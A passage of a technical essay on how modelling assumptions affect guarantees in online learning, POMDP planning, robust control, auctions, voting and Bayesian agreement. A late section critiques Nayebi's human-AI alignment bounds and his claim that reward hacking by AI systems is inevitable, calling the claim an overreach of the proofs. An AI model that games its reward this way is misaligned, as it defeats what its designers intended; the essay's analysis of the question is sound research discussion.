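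This argument assumes that the learner knows the distribution that limits the adversary. If real temperatures cluster in an unknown way, the natural limit is 1/σ times that unknown distribution. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses* (Chen and Yu, 2026) proves that the regret for predicting numbers can then grow like √(dT/σ), and that no learner can do substantially better in general. Moving 1/σ outside the logarithm multiplies the regret by about 5 for σ = 0.01 and by about 270 for σ = 10⁻⁶, ignoring other logarithms. *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* (Liu and Roy, 2026) finds a similar increase in regret when the learner forecasts probabilities. Assuming that the distribution is known therefore hides little difficulty if the adversary is heavily smoothed, but a lot if the smoothing is slight.

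### Planning with a hidden state

In the linear systems of the previous section, a Kalman filter could summarize all past measurements in a short estimate, but in a general system with a hidden state, the best action may depend on the whole history of actions and observations. The standard model of such a system is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which has a finite set of states, random transitions that depend on the agent's actions, and observations that depend on the state. Finding even a nearly optimal policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

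In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022), Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi noticed that the agent in one of the classic hardness proofs receives no information about the state. They assumed instead that observations are at least somewhat informative. A POMDP is γ-observable if, whenever two beliefs (probability distributions over states) differ by some amount, the observations they predict differ by at least γ times that amount. For example, a sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2.

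Under this assumption, an agent that starts with a wrong belief soon corrects it. The expected error after t steps is at most S(1 − γ⁴)^t for S states. With 100 states and γ = 1/2, the error falls below 0.01 within 143 steps, so a nearly optimal policy can ignore anything that happened more than 143 steps ago, however long the task lasts. Planning then takes quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log n) for problems of size n. For n = 1,000, this is about 10³⁰ operations, compared with 10³⁰¹ for 2^n.

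The algorithm is still impractical because, with 100 possible observations and two actions, there are about 10³²⁹ histories of 143 steps. But the bound has to cover every possible pattern of transitions, and in many systems the effect of the past will fade sooner.

It isn't enough for every pair of states to look different. Suppose the state is two bits, and the sensor reads one of them at random and reports which one it read. Any two states then produce different observations on average, but an agent that thinks the state is equally likely to be 00 or 11 expects the same readings as one that thinks it is equally likely to be 01 or 10. Golowich and colleagues showed that planning stays hard when the only guarantee is that every pair of states looks different, and that γ-observable planning can't be done in polynomial time.

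Both of these lower bounds assumed the exponential-time hypothesis, which has since been refuted. That doesn't make the bounds false, as Computational Complexity points out for such results in general. The new algorithm for 3-SAT is only slightly faster than exponential, so a weaker hypothesis might well be enough to support both bounds. The PSPACE-hardness of general planning never depended on the exponential-time hypothesis.

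### What an uncertain spring can do

Robust control has a test that is correct for one set of possible errors and far too strict for another. Consider a mass on a spring with a little friction:

x″ + 0.2x′ + (1 + δ)x = 0.

Here x is the position, x′ the velocity and x″ the acceleration, and δ is the error in the assumed stiffness. If δ is constant, the motion dies out for every δ above −1. Below −1 the spring pushes the mass away from the centre.

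The small-gain theorem ignores most of this information. It treats the spring and the error as two parts of a loop, and guarantees stability if the product of their greatest amplifications is less than 1, because any signal then shrinks on each trip round. At frequency ω, the nominal spring turns a force of size 1 into a movement of size

1/√((1 − ω²)² + 0.04ω²).

This is largest at ω² = 0.98, where it is about 5.03. The test therefore certifies only errors smaller than 1/5.03, or about 0.199.

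For the set of errors that the theorem allows, this limit is exact. Suppose the term δx is replaced by x passed through the filter

0.199 (0.895 − s)/(0.895 + s).

This filter multiplies the amplitude at every frequency by 0.199, but near the resonance its output lags by about 96°. The extra force is then almost in phase with the velocity and cancels the friction, so the oscillation never dies out, and with a slightly stronger filter it grows.

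A real stiffness can't lag like this, but it may vary with time. A stiffness error δ = ε cos 2t, which varies at twice the natural frequency, can build up the oscillation much as a child builds up height on a swing by standing and squatting twice per swing. The variation makes the amplitude grow at a rate of about ε/4, while friction makes it decay at a rate of 0.1, so the oscillation grows once ε exceeds about 0.4. The most harmful variation switches the stiffness to its lowest value whenever the mass moves outwards and to its highest whenever it returns. Solving the motion between switches shows that the oscillation then grows once the size of the error exceeds about 0.31.

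| What the error δ can do | Size at which stability can fail |
|---|---|
| Stay constant | 1, and only if negative |
| Oscillate as ε cos 2t | About 0.40 |
| Vary with time in any way | About 0.31 |
| Respond to the motion with any lag | About 0.20 |

The small-gain test is too strict by a factor of five or more when δ stands for the measurement error in a steel spring, but it may be exactly right when δ stands for an unmodelled motor with a lag.

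### The structured singular value

The structured singular value, μ, lets an engineer specify what kinds of error are possible. *A Convex Characterization of Robust Stability for Positive and Positively Dominated Linear Systems* (2015) gives the standard definition. If M describes the known system at one frequency, μ is 1 divided by the size of the smallest allowed error Δ for which

det(I − MΔ) = 0.

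This condition means the loop can sustain an oscillation at that frequency. If no allowed error satisfies the condition, μ is zero. The system is stable for all allowed errors up to size α if αμ stays below 1 at every frequency.

For the spring, a sustained oscillation at frequency ω requires δ = −(1 − ω² + 0.2iω). If δ may be any complex number, μ reaches 5.03 and the limit is again 0.199. If δ must be real, only ω = 0 works, which gives δ = −1 and μ = 1. So the new test gives the true limit for negative constant errors, though it still limits positive ones, which are harmless.

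The gain can be larger with several errors. Suppose one uncertain component feeds another with an amplification of 10, but nothing feeds back. Then

M = [0 10; 0 0],

where the semicolon separates the rows. If each component has only its own error, I − MΔ always has determinant 1, so no error of any size can create an oscillation. A test that allows every possible matrix Δ would include an imaginary connection from the second component back to the first, and would certify only errors below 0.1.

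Computing μ exactly is hard, so engineers usually compute an upper and a lower bound. If the upper bound is below the limit, the system is stable for every allowed error. If the lower bound is above the limit, some allowed error makes the system unstable. The usual upper bound comes from rescaling the signals. In the two-component example, changing the units of one signal can make the 10 arbitrarily small, which correctly shows that μ is zero.

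*dkpy* (2025), a paper on a Python package for robust control, explains that in practice engineers check a finite grid of frequencies. If δ is a real constant, the spring's μ is 1 at frequency zero and 0 at every other frequency, so a grid without zero would miss the only possible failure.

The upper bound's extra caution, compared with the exact value, is sometimes warranted. *Bounded Real Lemma and structured singular value versus diagonal scaling* (2014) reports an argument that the upper bound makes more physical sense because it allows errors to vary with time, as real disturbances nearly always do. Newer methods test constant and time-varying errors together, or use information about lag as well as size. Woolcock and Schmid (2024) show in *Phase Robustness Analysis for Structured Perturbations in MIMO LTI Systems* that adding lag information can certify more systems than μ alone.

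### When someone looks for the bad case

Attackers search a system for weaknesses, unlike wind or measurement errors. An optimizer can have the same effect as an attacker because it tends to exploit errors in its model. If one in a million random inputs causes a failure, an ordinary user may never see one, but someone who tries ten million random inputs can expect about ten failures.

Smoothed analysis already allows for much of this, since the adversary chooses everything except the noise. In Haghtalab and colleagues' model, the adversary also sees all previous rounds. But the adversary must not be able to remove the noise or choose its value. A reading of a patient's temperature will always contain some measurement error, but someone who types numbers straight into a program can repeat the halving attack up to the limit of the program's precision.

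An attacker who can retry has partial control over the noise. Suppose they can draw m examples from their distribution and submit the worst one. The submitted example falls in any given region at most m times as often as a single draw would, so σ is effectively divided by m. In the example above, a thousand retries raise the regret bound for thresholds from about 390 to about 480 if the base distribution is known. If it is unknown, a thousand retries can multiply the bound by about 32.

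Smoothness can also fail to rule out the worst case. Suppose vectors of length at most 1 arrive one at a time, and an algorithm must add or subtract each one so that the running total stays small. This resembles keeping two groups of patients balanced in a medical trial. If an adversary always sends a vector of length 1 at right angles to the current total, either sign makes the total longer, and its length after T rounds is √T. A smoothed adversary can instead choose at random from a thin slab of nearly perpendicular vectors, and Haghtalab and colleagues prove that such an adversary can still force growth of order √T. The total stays small if the vectors must also be equally spread over all directions.

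Noise that the designer adds is safer because an attacker can't remove it. The simplex guarantee with perturbed bounds covers every suitably scaled input, as long as nobody can predict the solver's random numbers. But adding noise works only if the answer to the perturbed problem is good enough for the original one. This is true for a solver, whose users accept errors of 10⁻⁶ anyway. Blurring each temperature before looking at it doesn't help a learner against the halving attack. The regret might fall, because the best threshold for blurred temperatures would also make many mistakes, but the learner would still be wrong half the time.

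Assuming that observations are informative can also be reasonable. Golowich and colleagues point out that a designer can often add or improve sensors but usually can't change how the system moves between states. The assumption is reasonable for a warehouse robot with working sensors, but not if an opponent can block them or hide the relevant facts.

Changes in the spring's stiffness do the most harm when they stay in step with the motion. Random variation of the same size rarely stays in step for long, but an attacker who can measure the position and adjust the stiffness can time every change. An engineer who expects such an attack should use the limit of 0.31, or 0.199 if the attacker can also apply a lagging force.

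## Limited computation

In several of the learning problems above, noise barely increased the data a learner needed but made the computation take impractically long. When several people interact, limited computation can also change their incentives, and the effect depends on whose computation is limited.

### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction

In a combinatorial auction, people bid for bundles of items, such as radio licences for neighbouring regions. The auctioneer wants the items to go to the people who value them most, but only the bidders know their own values. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction solves this problem by choosing the allocation with the highest total of bids and charging each winner for the loss they cause the others. That loss is the total the others could have had without the winner, minus the total they actually get.

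Suppose bidder 1 offers 10 for items A and B together, bidder 2 values A at 9, and bidder 3 values B at 9. The best allocation gives A to bidder 2 and B to bidder 3, for a total value of 18. The other bidders would get a total value of 10 without bidder 2 and get 9 with bidder 2, so bidder 2 pays the difference of 1 and gains 8.

The auction is truthful, meaning that honest bidding is always a best choice. A bidder's gain is their own value for what they win, plus the others' bids for what the others win, minus an amount the bidder can't influence. Each bidder therefore wants the allocation that maximizes the sum of the first two terms. If the bidder is honest, an auctioneer who optimizes exactly will choose that allocation.

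But finding the best allocation is NP-hard, even if each bidder is single-minded, meaning that they want only one particular bundle. Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham, in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, show this with a network in which every link is an item and every node is a bidder who offers 1 for all of its links. Two connected nodes can't both win, so the best allocation is the largest group of nodes with no links between them. Finding such a group is a classic NP-hard problem.

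### Incentives under an approximate allocation

Suppose the auctioneer instead uses a greedy rule, which accepts bids from highest to lowest and skips any that conflict with an earlier winner. If everyone bids honestly, bidder 1 gets both items for its bid of 10, and bidder 2 gains nothing. If bidder 2 bids 11 for A, the greedy rule gives A to bidder 2 and B to bidder 3. Bidder 2 still pays 10 − 9 = 1 and gains 8, so the auction is no longer truthful.

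In this case the lie raises the total value from 10 to 18, because it corrects the auctioneer's mistake. But bidder 2 has to guess what the others will bid. If bidder 3 had offered only 0.5 for B, bidder 2 would have paid 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 for an item worth 9. No single bid is best in both cases, whereas in the exact auction bidder 2 could ignore the others and bid 9.

A bidder who bids honestly can even lose money. In an example from Lehmann and colleagues, Red bids 10 for item a, Green bids 19 for a and b together, and Blue bids 8 for b. The auctioneer ranks bids by average price per item, so Red and Blue win. Without Red, Green would have won with 19, so the VCG formula charges Red 19 − 8 = 11, which is more than Red bid.

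A bidder can't influence the amount subtracted in the formula for its gain, so it can gain at most the difference between the best total and the total the auctioneer finds when that bidder is honest. This limit is 18 − 10 = 8 for bidder 2 and 19 − 18 = 1 for Red, and both can gain exactly that much by lying. If the auctioneer always gets within 1% of the best total, no lie can gain more than 1% of that total. Assuming exact optimization is therefore fairly harmless when the auctioneer has a nearly exact method, although 1% of the total in a large auction may still be a lot to a small bidder.

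### Repairs for single-minded bidders

Lehmann and colleagues restore exact truthfulness by changing the payments. Under their greedy rules, a winning bid still wins if the bidder offers more for the same bundle. Each bidder therefore has a critical value that the bid must exceed to win. The auctioneer charges winners their critical values and losers nothing. Bidders can't lower their price by changing the amount they bid, and honest bidders win whenever the price is below their value. Asking for extra items can only raise the price.

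In the first example, bidder 1 now wins and pays 9, because any bid below 9 would rank after the other two. Bidder 2 could still win by bidding 11, but would pay 10 for an item worth 9. Honest bidding is again a best choice, but the allocation is still worth only 10 instead of 18.

A better ranking can improve the allocation. Lehmann and colleagues divide each bid by the square root of the number of items in it, and prove that with k items for sale, the allocation is worth at least 1/√k of the best one. Here bidder 1's score falls to about 7.1, so the other two bidders win and the total value is 18. Both pay nothing, because each would have won with any positive bid. The exact VCG auction would have collected 2.

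With 100 items, the guarantee is only a tenth of the best total. But Lehmann and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more, even when bidders are honest, unless efficient randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP. Requiring truthfulness therefore barely lowers the worst-case guarantee for single-minded bidders. The restriction to such bidders is sometimes realistic. Lehmann and colleagues cite a report that bidders for timber rights in New Zealand typically wanted all the locations in one particular area.

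### When truthfulness and speed conflict

In 2008, Christos Papadimitriou, Michael Schapira and Yaron Singer showed that for some problems, requiring truthfulness reduces the value that fast methods can guarantee by much more. In their problem, a government chooses a fixed number of public projects from a list of m, and each citizen gets less from an extra project the more the government has already chosen. If the government knew everyone's preferences, it could quickly find a set of projects worth at least 63% of the best one. With unlimited computation, it could use VCG payments to get honest reports and find the best set. But under a standard complexity assumption, no fast, truthful, deterministic method can guarantee much more than 1/√m of the best value, which is 1% for 10,000 projects.

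The proof shows that a truthful method for this problem has to optimize exactly over some fixed list of project sets. A short list misses good sets for some preferences, while a long one contains a smaller version of the whole problem, which is still NP-hard. *The Computational Complexity of Truthfulness in Combinatorial Auctions* (2012) proves similar hardness results for auctions.

Unlimited computation and honest participants are each fairly harmless assumptions here if the other one is true, but dropping both makes the guarantee collapse.

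### Whether elections are too hard to manipulate

Limited computation might also help a designer, if it stops people from finding lies that would benefit them. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that if a voting rule has at least three candidates, each of them can win, and no voter is a dictator, then in some situation a voter gets a better result by misreporting their preferences.

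For example, suppose nine people each vote for one candidate, and ties go to the candidate who comes first in the alphabet. Four vote for A, four vote for B, and the last voter prefers C to B and B to A. An honest vote for C leaves a tie, which A wins. By voting for B, the last voter gets their second choice instead of their third.

In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that a voting rule could be safe in practice if finding a successful lie took too long. They found a rule that makes finding one NP-hard, even for a voter who knows everyone else's vote. Under this rule, candidates score points for the rivals they would beat head to head, and the strength of those rivals breaks ties. Bartholdi and James Orlin later proved that manipulation is also NP-hard under the single transferable vote, which several countries use.

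However, NP-hardness doesn't protect an election from manipulation when there are few candidates. With five candidates there are only 120 possible rankings, so a voter who knows the other votes can try them all. With 20 candidates there are about 2.4 × 10^18 rankings, too many to try, but most elections might still be easy to manipulate, just as the simplex method is fast on most linear programs despite its exponential worst case.

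Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan showed in 2008 that voters who lie at random benefit surprisingly often. They assumed three candidates, uniformly random votes, and a rule that treats all candidates alike and is not close to a dictatorship. If a random voter switches to a random ranking, the chance that this voter benefits shrinks only polynomially as the number of voters grows. In the nine-voter example, two of the six possible rankings put B first, so the last voter would succeed one time in three by choosing a ranking at random. Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz later extended the result to any number of candidates and to rules that favour some candidates over others.

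"Often" here means only that the chance isn't exponentially small, and in a large election it can still be tiny because one vote rarely changes the result. Real votes aren't uniformly random either, so a rule might still be hard to manipulate for the votes that people actually cast. But anyone who relies on that needs evidence about those votes, which worst-case hardness doesn't provide. Assuming voters with unlimited computing power therefore exaggerates the danger of manipulation less than Bartholdi and his colleagues had hoped.

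### Aumann's agreement theorem

A third result concerns two Bayesians who started from the same probabilities (a common prior) but have since seen different evidence. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if their current estimates of some quantity are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the estimates, both know that both know them, and so on.

Suppose Alice and Bob each see one of two fair coins. They want to estimate a score that starts at 0, gains 2/3 if Alice's coin is heads, and gains 1/3 if Bob's is. Alice sees heads and estimates 0.83. Bob sees tails and estimates 0.33. When Alice announces her estimate, Bob can tell that her coin is heads, so he revises his own to 0.67. When he announces his new estimate, Alice can tell that his coin is tails, and she agrees on 0.67.

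Aumann's theorem doesn't bound how long such a conversation takes. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson proved that 1/(δε²) messages are always enough for two people's estimates to differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε and δ both equal to 1/4, that is 64 messages, regardless of how much evidence the two people have.

The proof tracks the average square of the latest estimate over all the situations the prior allows. When Bob hears Alice's estimate and combines it with his own evidence, the average square rises by exactly the average squared difference between her estimate and his new one. If the two differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the increase is more than δε². The quantity being estimated lies between 0 and 1, so the average square of the estimate cannot exceed 1, and there can be at most 1/(δε²) such increases.

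Agreement doesn't imply accuracy. If Alice and Bob each see only their own coin and want to know whether the two match, both estimate the probability at 1/2, so they agree immediately and learn nothing, although together they have the answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists two questions that Aaronson's work leaves open: when the agreed estimate is roughly correct, and when people can reach agreement with efficient computation.

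### Bayesians with limited computing time

Perfect Bayesians may have to average over an enormous number of possible situations before every message. Aaronson showed that agents with limited computation can imitate them by sampling. Alice imagines many situations that fit her evidence. For each one, she imagines many situations that would fit Bob's evidence there, then many that would fit her own evidence in each of those, and so on, with one level for each message. She uses these samples to estimate what a perfect Bayesian would say.

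Small sampling errors could still change a message completely if the true estimate lies close to a threshold. Aaronson's agents therefore hide these errors by adding random noise to their messages. Even an observer with unlimited computing power could then hardly distinguish the agents from perfect Bayesians who add the same noise.

The number of steps doesn't depend on how much evidence the agents have, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). When ε and δ are both 1/2, the conversation takes at most 16 messages, but the bound on the computation exceeds 2^36,864 calls to the agents' basic subroutines. Aaronson expects better methods to need far fewer calls, especially for agents who can directly imagine situations that fit the conversation so far.

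One of these subroutines samples situations that fit either person's evidence. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) describes Aaronson's result as a reduction from taking part in the conversation to computing and sampling from correct posteriors, the probabilities after seeing the evidence. Such sampling can itself be very hard.

Aaronson concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement, and that explanations of disagreement should focus on why people have different priors. The argument is convincing for communication, because two people could exchange 64 messages. It is weaker for computation, because the theorem shows that the computation required doesn't grow with the amount of evidence but doesn't provide a practical method.

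### Lower bounds for humans and AI systems

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) applies this approach to AI alignment. In its model, N agents, some human and some AI, must agree on M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each of up to D possible states. The agents may start with different priors, but with high probability every pair must end up with estimates within ε of each other.

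Nayebi's general lower bound states that for some objectives and priors, the agents must exchange at least on the order of

MN² log(1/ε)

bits, however they communicate and however much they can compute. In a June 2026 talk on the same work, Nayebi summarized the reasoning as an operating principle: people should avoid in practice whatever is already inefficient for ideal, cooperative agents.

The monotonicity argument supports this principle for weaker agents. An agent with unlimited computation can send any message that a limited agent can, so limiting computation can only reduce the ways agents can communicate. The bound also counts only bits, so the amount of computation the ideal agents use doesn't affect it.

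However, the bound covers limited agents only if they must still agree on what their evidence supports. Aaronson points out that two limited agents who ignored their evidence and both answered 1/3 would agree without exchanging any messages. The bound also doesn't extend to easier objectives. In the hard case behind the proof, each objective depends on its own private random numbers, so agreeing on one gives no information about the others. Human values may be more closely related than these objectives.

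The factor of N² also looks too large. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) proves the bound with an objective proportional to the sum of the agents' private numbers. It shows that each pair of agents needs about log(1/ε) bits, then adds up all the pairs, but one message can help many pairs. Suppose 100 agents each contribute between 0 and 1/2 to the sum, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 5%. Adding up the pairs gives about 28,000 bits. But 99 of the agents could each send their number to the last agent, rounded to 13 bits, and receive the rounded total back in 19 bits. That takes 3,168 bits and brings every agent's estimate within 0.01 of the others. The proof therefore seems to support only a factor of N.

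This problem doesn't affect the factor of M, on which Nayebi bases his main advice: to align AI systems with a small set of values instead of all human values. For one person and one AI system with a million unrelated objectives and the same ε and δ, each must send about 5.6 million bits. A computer can easily send that much (0.7 megabytes), but a person answering a yes/no question every five seconds without a break would need almost 11 months. The bound is a serious obstacle if a person has to supply the information and the objectives really are unrelated, or if M is astronomically large.

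### Lower bounds for particular protocols

Nayebi gets stronger bounds by restricting how the agents communicate. One of these bounds adds a term proportional to D, the number of states, which is about a billion for thirty yes/no features. This bound assumes that each bit changes the relative likelihood of any two states by at most a fixed factor, and that the agents first construct a common prior in a particular way.

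Another bound applies to agents who rely on samples drawn before the conversation, as Aaronson's limited agents do. If their priors differ only on a state with a probability of about one in a million, they may need about a million samples to find the difference. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, is "globally inevitable" when the number of states is large.

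That conclusion goes further than the proofs, which cover only particular kinds of protocol. Someone who suspects where a rare disagreement lies can ask about it directly instead of waiting for a random sample to find it. Nayebi similarly recommends concentrating oversight on the states that matter most for safety.

### What the upper bounds assume

Nayebi also proves that agreement is possible. His ideal agents exchange estimates until their beliefs are compatible with a common prior, adopt that prior, and then follow Aaronson's protocol. The number of messages is at most on the order of

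MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

This guarantee assumes that the agents cooperate, update as perfect Bayesians and have unlimited computation. It also assumes that each agent knows what every other agent would know in each possible state. None of these assumptions is conservative for the guarantee, since a real agent may be unable to follow the protocol.

Limited agents in Nayebi's model can evaluate the objectives and sample from each other's priors. The bound on their computing time includes a factor of B^(N²D), where B is the number of samples for each branch of the tree. With two agents, ten states and ε = 1/2, the first stage takes ideal agents about 40 messages. For limited agents, B must be at least 80, which makes the bound about 80^40, or 10^76, steps. Both figures ignore constants.

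Nayebi's description of the upper and lower bounds as closely matching is true only for the restricted protocols whose lower bound includes D. For protocols in general, the gap is very large. With two agents, one objective, a billion states and ε = 0.01, the lower bound is a few bits and the upper bound is billions of messages.

A huge upper bound isn't evidence that a problem is hard, because a better method may exist. For two limited agents who already share a prior, with ε and δ equal to 1/2, Nayebi calculates a bound of about 10^(10^13) subroutine calls. Aaronson's older analysis of the same case gives roughly 10^11,000. Both numbers are impractical, but they differ because of the proofs rather than the difficulty of agreeing.

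## Common knowledge and rationality in mechanism design

Mechanism design is the study of how to choose rules so that self-interested players bring about the outcome the designer wants. The VCG auction, for example, assumes little about the players apart from the computation it requires, because honest bidding is best whatever the others believe or do. Many other mechanisms assume much more: that all players are rational, that this is common knowledge, and that the designer knows what each player believes about the others.

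### Taking the whole surplus with side bets

Suppose a seller has one item and two possible buyers. Each buyer values the item at 10 or 20 with equal probability and knows only their own value. The other buyer has the same value with probability (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation between the two values. If r is 0.2, this probability is 60%.

In a second-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays the other bid. A buyer who values the item at 20 gains 10 if the other buyer's value is 10, which has probability 0.4, and otherwise gains nothing, so the expected gain is 0.4 × 10 = 4. A buyer with a value of 10 never gains anything.

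In the 1980s, Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed how the seller can take the remaining 4. Each bidder must also accept a side bet on the other buyer's bid, paying the seller 12 if that bid is 20 and receiving 8 if it is 10. For a buyer with a value of 10, the bet costs 0.4 × 12 − 0.6 × 8 = 0 on average. For a buyer with a value of 20, it costs 0.6 × 12 − 0.4 × 8 = 4, which is what that buyer expects to gain from the auction. A buyer's own bid doesn't affect their side bet, so honest bidding is still best. On average, both kinds of buyer break even, and the seller collects the item's full value to the buyer who values it most.

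*Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019) describes the general condition under which the seller can construct such bets. The condition, called convex independence, is that no buyer type's beliefs about the other buyers are a weighted average of the beliefs of that buyer's other types. With finitely many types, almost any set of beliefs satisfies this. In 1992, R. Preston McAfee and Philip Reny extended the method to continuous values, where the seller can leave each buyer with as little surplus as the seller likes.

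In the example, the buyer must pay 2.5(1 − r²)/r if the other bid is high, and receives 2.5(1 − r)²/r if it is low. Both amounts grow without limit as the correlation falls:

| Correlation r | Buyer pays if the other bids 20 | Buyer receives if the other bids 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 250 | 245 |
| 0.001 | 2,500 | 2,495 |

If r is exactly zero, no such bet works, because both kinds of buyer have the same beliefs and would expect to pay the same amount on it. The seller then earns 15 from the best auction. For any positive r, however small, the seller earns 17.5 − 2.5r, so even a slight correlation raises revenue from 15 to almost 17.5.

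*Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) calls the result a puzzle, because it suggests that private information is often worth nothing to the people who have it. The usual explanation is that the assumptions are unrealistic, and the example shows how much each one matters.

One assumption is that buyers are risk neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain. At r = 0.01, a buyer with a value of 10 has to accept a nearly even bet of about 250 for an average profit of zero. A buyer who is even slightly risk-averse would refuse.

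Another such assumption is unlimited liability. If a buyer never has to pay more than 5 on the side bet, the best bet at r = 0.2 takes only 1.67 of the high-value buyer's gain of 4. At r = 0.01, it takes about 0.10 out of 4.95, so the jump at zero correlation disappears.

The seller also has to know the buyers' beliefs very precisely, because an error of 0.01 in r is enough to ruin the scheme. Suppose the seller designs the bets for r = 0.01. If the true correlation is zero, a buyer with a value of 10 would lose about 2.5 on average by taking part, so they stay away. If it is 0.02, the same happens to a buyer with a value of 20.

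*Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) defends the seller's side of the common knowledge assumption. If the true distribution of values is one of a finite list, the seller can use samples from it instead of knowing it exactly. The paper suggests criticizing the assumptions that buyers have precise knowledge and that they take part whenever they break even on average. *Uncertainty and Robustness* studies buyers who consider a range of probabilities possible, and finds that the seller can't extract the full surplus once that range is wide enough.

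### The Moore–Repullo mechanism

In the auction, each buyer knew something the other didn't. Mechanism designers can achieve even more under complete information, where all the players know the relevant facts but outsiders don't. Suppose a buyer and a seller both know whether a good is worth 14 or 10 to the buyer, but no court can tell. They want a contract under which the buyer pays the true value.

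Moore and Repullo (1988) showed that rules with at most three stages can implement almost any such arrangement. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, illustrate the method with an example from Oliver Hart and John Moore:

1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". After "high", the buyer pays 14 and the game ends.
2. After "low", the seller can accept a price of 10 or challenge the announcement. A challenged buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party.
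3. The challenged buyer can then buy the good for 6. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives the 6 and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

Rational players reason backward from the last stage. If the good is worth 14, a challenged buyer accepts the offer, because 14 − 6 = 8 is better than a 50% chance of the good, which is worth 7. The seller therefore gets 15 by challenging a lie and 10 by accepting it. A buyer who lies gets 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, while an honest buyer gets 0. If the good is worth 10, a challenged buyer refuses the offer, because 10 − 6 = 4 is less than 5, the value of the same chance. The seller would then lose 4 by challenging, so the seller doesn't challenge an honest "low".

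Honesty is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only equilibrium where the players' plans are still best from every later stage onward, including stages they never expect to reach.

### What small doubts do to it

Aghion and colleagues then suppose that each player sees a signal of the good's value that is almost always right. For example, the seller's signal might be wrong about 1% of the time and the buyer's only 0.01% of the time, with both values equally likely at first.

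If buyers always reported honestly, a seller who saw "high" but heard "low" would conclude that their own signal was probably wrong. The odds would be 200 to 1 that the good is worth 10, so the seller wouldn't challenge. A buyer who sees "high" could then say "low" and save 4, so honesty is not an equilibrium. Aghion and colleagues prove that even if the players can randomize, no sequence of equilibria approaches honest play as the errors shrink to zero.

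Under common knowledge, nothing the buyer says can change the seller's mind about the good. But if there is even slight doubt, what the buyer says becomes evidence, and the seller may trust it more than their own signal.

A different pattern of errors creates a bad equilibrium. Suppose that when the two signals disagree, the good is usually worth 10. Then there is an equilibrium in which the buyer always says "low" and the seller never challenges. If the seller did challenge, the buyer would infer that the seller had seen "low" and would refuse the offer. The seller would then have to pay the fine, so the seller does better by not challenging. When the buyer's signal is high, the buyer pays 10 for a good that is usually worth 14, and this shortfall of 4 does not shrink as the errors become rarer.

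Redesigning the stages can't remove this problem. A rule is Maskin monotonic if it keeps choosing the same outcome whenever a change in circumstances doesn't lower that outcome in anyone's ranking. A rule that sets the price equal to the good's true value violates this condition. When the value rises from 10 to 14, a sale at 10 doesn't fall in either player's ranking, yet the rule changes the price to 14. Aghion and colleagues prove that any finite mechanism that implements a non-monotonic rule under complete information has a bad equilibrium under some arbitrarily small doubts.

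Under the theorem, a critic can choose which doubts to introduce. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) objects that people typically know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and it considers only doubts consistent with this. That restriction would exclude the bad equilibrium above, where both signals are equally accurate, but it would not restore honesty in the earlier example, where the buyer is the better-informed player.

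### Laboratory tests

*The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar mechanism on 348 students in Melbourne. In each round, a buyer received a container worth 70 or 20, and the buyer and seller each saw the colour of a ball drawn from it. In some rounds the colour revealed the value for certain, and in others 5% or 10% of the balls had the wrong colour. The buyer then announced a value and, if unchallenged, paid half of it. The fines were 25, and a challenged buyer could buy at 5 above the announced value. Unlike in the earlier example, the seller could also challenge a high announcement, although this was never rational.

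| Balls of the wrong colour | Buyers who saw "high" but announced 20 | Sellers who saw "high" and challenged a 20 | Sellers who saw "low" and challenged a 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 93.4% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 45.9% | 85.2% | 20.7% |
| 10% | 52.2% | 88.6% | 18.8% |

In a further experiment, an error rate of just 1% produced about as many lies as 5% did.

Theory predicts the extra challenges in the last column. Suppose an honest buyer saw "low", announces 20 and receives a challenge. If the buyer thinks only sellers who saw "high" challenge, the buyer will consider the container equally likely to be worth 20 or 70, so an offer of 25 looks attractive. Sellers can exploit this by challenging honest buyers. The extra lies are harder to explain, because purely selfish buyers don't lie in the equilibrium the experimenters consider most relevant. The theory predicts lies only if buyers have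 some taste for revenge.

The lies in the rounds without noise are more surprising, because sellers nearly always challenged them. In a follow-up without noise, buyers estimated that sellers would challenge an honest "high" 30.4% of the time and a lie 58.7% of the time. The real figures were 9.1% and 85.0%. An honest buyer of a container worth 70 gets 35 if unchallenged and −25 if challenged, while a liar gets 60 if unchallenged and 20 if challenged. At the buyers' average estimates, honesty earns an average of about 17 and lying about 37, but at the real frequencies honesty earns about 30 and lying 26. Buyers who always lied also never found out how sellers treated honest buyers.

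When the experimenters removed the seller's right to challenge a high announcement, the rate of lying in the second half of the sessions fell to 7.1% without noise and 27.0% with 10% noise. Most of the lying without noise therefore came from distrust of the seller's rationality. Noise still raised the rate by about 20 percentage points.

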